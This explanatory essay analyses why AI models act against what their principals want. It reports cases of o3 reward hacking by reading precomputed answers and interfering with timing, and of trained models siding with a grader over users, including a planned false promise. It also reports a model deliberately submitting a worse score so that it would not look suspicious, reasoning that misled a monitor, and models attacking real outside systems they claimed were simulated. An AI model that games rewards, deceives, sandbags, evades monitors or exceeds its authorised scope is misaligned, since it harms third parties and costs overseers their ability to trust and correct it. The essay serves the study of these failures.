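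Getting a model to make the judgment explicitly may not be enough. Anthropic asked its research model whether it would still take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. The model said no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it continued with the task anyway. It usually either narrowed what it did or argued that its targets were simulated, which let it continue without giving up its stated principle.

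*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the testing organization METR, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. In one run, o3 instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with how the software measured time. When METR asked about this kind of behavior, o3 said that it wasn't what the user wanted. Failure to understand the designers' intention doesn't fit as an explanation for a system that can describe that intention correctly, though it could explain why earlier systems gamed their scores.

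### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores a model's outputs. If the grader rewards exactly what users and developers want, a model that tries to score well behaves like one that tries to serve people. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two aims by changing what models believed about the grader.

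They had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained copies of o3 on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that users preferred the opposite, while another copy learned the reverse. The choice of style was harmless, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described what each party liked but not how AI systems behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. For a style *f*, the researchers calculated

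gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, users don't) − *R*(users want *f*, grader doesn't),

where *R* is the share of programs written in that style. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of 0. One that always followed the grader would have a gap of 1, and one that always followed users would have a gap of −1. (To average results across styles, the researchers used the same comparison in log-odds.)

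The opposition between the grader and users matters. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about only one party, and the model often inferred that others wanted the same thing. It might then follow the grader's taste because it thought this would please users.

The team tested four versions of o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or of OpenAI's leadership. Their behavior changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, but weak or mixed on some sets.

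Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the model had learned | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
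| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In one run, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then planned a false promise, which it called "explicit deception" in its reasoning. It had information about what its developers wanted but acted on what it thought would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, produced a similar pattern.

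These results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. Training on the fictional documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. However, the method was usually correct when Højmark and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to please a particular party. It also detected a change in an open model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks while another team trained it. After that training, the model's average gap in favor of the grader on one coding style was 86 points, up from 33.

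The grader in these experiments is a scoring process without a mind, but a model that anticipates its scores is doing something similar to predicting what a person will approve of. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, and that steering the model against it changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. This intervention is causal evidence that the representation affects what the model does, though the representation doesn't serve the user.

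### Predicting what people will believe

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, the system might know the diamond was gone while the owners saw nothing wrong. The owners therefore train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and reward answers that match what they believe.

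The system could learn to report what it knows, or it could learn to work out what a person watching the camera would believe and report that. The two methods give the same answers whenever the people giving the rewards are right. If they are sometimes wrong, training favors the second method. Suppose they check 1,000 answers and the camera has fooled them in 20 cases. A truthful system would match their beliefs 980 times, while one that reported their beliefs back to them would match every time. Christiano and his colleagues considered several ways to train a system to report what it knows, and described a way each could fail.

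This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a better model of the user will be enough. If the woman asked, "Are my files safe?", an assistant could accurately model her beliefs about the new backup and use that model to give her the answer she expects. Such an assistant would score well on false-belief tasks, but its answer would lead her to lose her files.

No one has shown that a widely used assistant works this way in general, but some models have behaved in ways that fit part of the description. According to Højmark and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To do this, it had to predict what a person would conclude from its score.

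The evidence about Mythos 5 is weaker. When Anthropic described a question about harm as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers, compared with 13 percent otherwise. The model may have adjusted its answers to its audience, but the change in wording could also have affected the answers in some other way.

Moore and colleagues' persuasion experiment with o3 suggested that a model can also change people's beliefs without modeling their minds well. Similarly, Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The reasoning described everything as simulated, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning, but about half of them when researchers removed it. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight, so a developer who looked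 only for deliberate deception would have missed the problem.

### Which failures a better model would fix

An assistant may fail to infer what its principal wants, infer it but not use it, or use what it knows about people for some other purpose. These failures can all lead to the same harmful action, but they call for different remedies.

| What goes wrong | What a developer might see | What should help |
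|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't infer the intent | It answers wrongly when asked what the principal wants, but acts well once told | A better model of the principal |
| It infers the intent but doesn't use it | It answers correctly and acts wrongly, but acts well after a reminder | Training or prompts that connect the inference to the decision |
| It uses its knowledge for another end | It answers correctly, but its actions depend on what it thinks will earn a reward or escape notice | Changes to what training rewards |

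The Opus 4.7 case comes closest of these to a failure to infer intent. The model believed that the testers had arranged for it to attack a real company, and it mostly held back when it learned otherwise. A better model of the testers might have made it question why they hadn't mentioned such an unusual arrangement. But it acknowledged after a single question that nobody had given permission, so it may also have failed to use information it already had.

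The models in the UK institute's experiments seem to have had the relevant information without using it. The late version of o3 knew what its developers wanted but followed the grader instead. In that situation, a more accurate model of people could do harm, because the system could use it to please or mislead them more reliably.

Mythos 5's conduct in Anthropic's tests is harder to classify. A model that treated "no internet access" as the testers' belief rather than a fact would have had a reason to check whether it was true. But Mythos 5 often went ahead even when it said its target might be real, so more accurate beliefs would probably not have been enough to stop it.

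The changes that helped most in Anthropic's experiments reduced the pressure to finish or told the model what it had to avoid. When the instructions allowed the research model to end an impossible task without a penalty, it always abandoned the task within four turns of finding that its target was down. A version of Mythos 5 trained more on tasks where the right response was to accept failure averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

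Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when it was reminded, immediately before its next action, that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When it took three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent. During a long task, an assistant therefore has to keep acting on the principal's intent after learning it at the beginning.

The behavioral view gets some support here. A rule against touching any system the testers hadn't named would have protected the outside companies, even if the AI had no model of what the testers believed. This rule resembles the one against deleting the last complete backup, and it has the same weakness. If the testers had forgotten to name a machine they wanted attacked, an AI following the rule would have left that machine alone.

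### What single incidents cannot show

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. By September the company had withdrawn that interpretation and acknowledged that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs, which are weak evidence of what the models represented or why they acted.

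Anthropic's researchers also checked whether Mythos 5's internal activity matched its statements, using a tool that translates a network's activity into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. But the output sometimes contains fabrications, and Anthropic considers the result only weak evidence that the model doubted what it was saying.

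We also can't distinguish a stable tendency from luck in a single run. The research model stopped its attack when it recognized a real company, which looks like respect for what the testers would have wanted. But when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off only 5.5 percent of the time. If each stretch of that length gave it a fresh 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have about a 68 percent chance of stopping within 20 stretches. If the same considerations decided every stretch, it might never stop, and we can't determine from the incident alone which is closer to the truth.

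The incidents also don't show how often ordinary assistants ignore what people want. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, but in most of those transcripts the model probably didn't have the same opportunity. In the known cases, the testers had turned off the usual safeguards and told the models to break into something. The limits of a test can be unclear even to the people involved. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK institute and the AI companies had not fully agreed on how the tests with internet access should work.

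Replays and simulated tests provide more data but have their own problems. A replay starts from a record in which the model has already chosen a course, so it may partly measure the model's tendency to continue on that course. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct this time because the tests were simulated.

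Good behavior in a simulation is ambiguous too. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in Järviniemi and colleagues' replays of the UK incident, but its reasoning more often raised the possibility of an alignment test. A model might leave the maintainer alone because it respects him or only because it suspects a test, and the replays can't distinguish these reasons.
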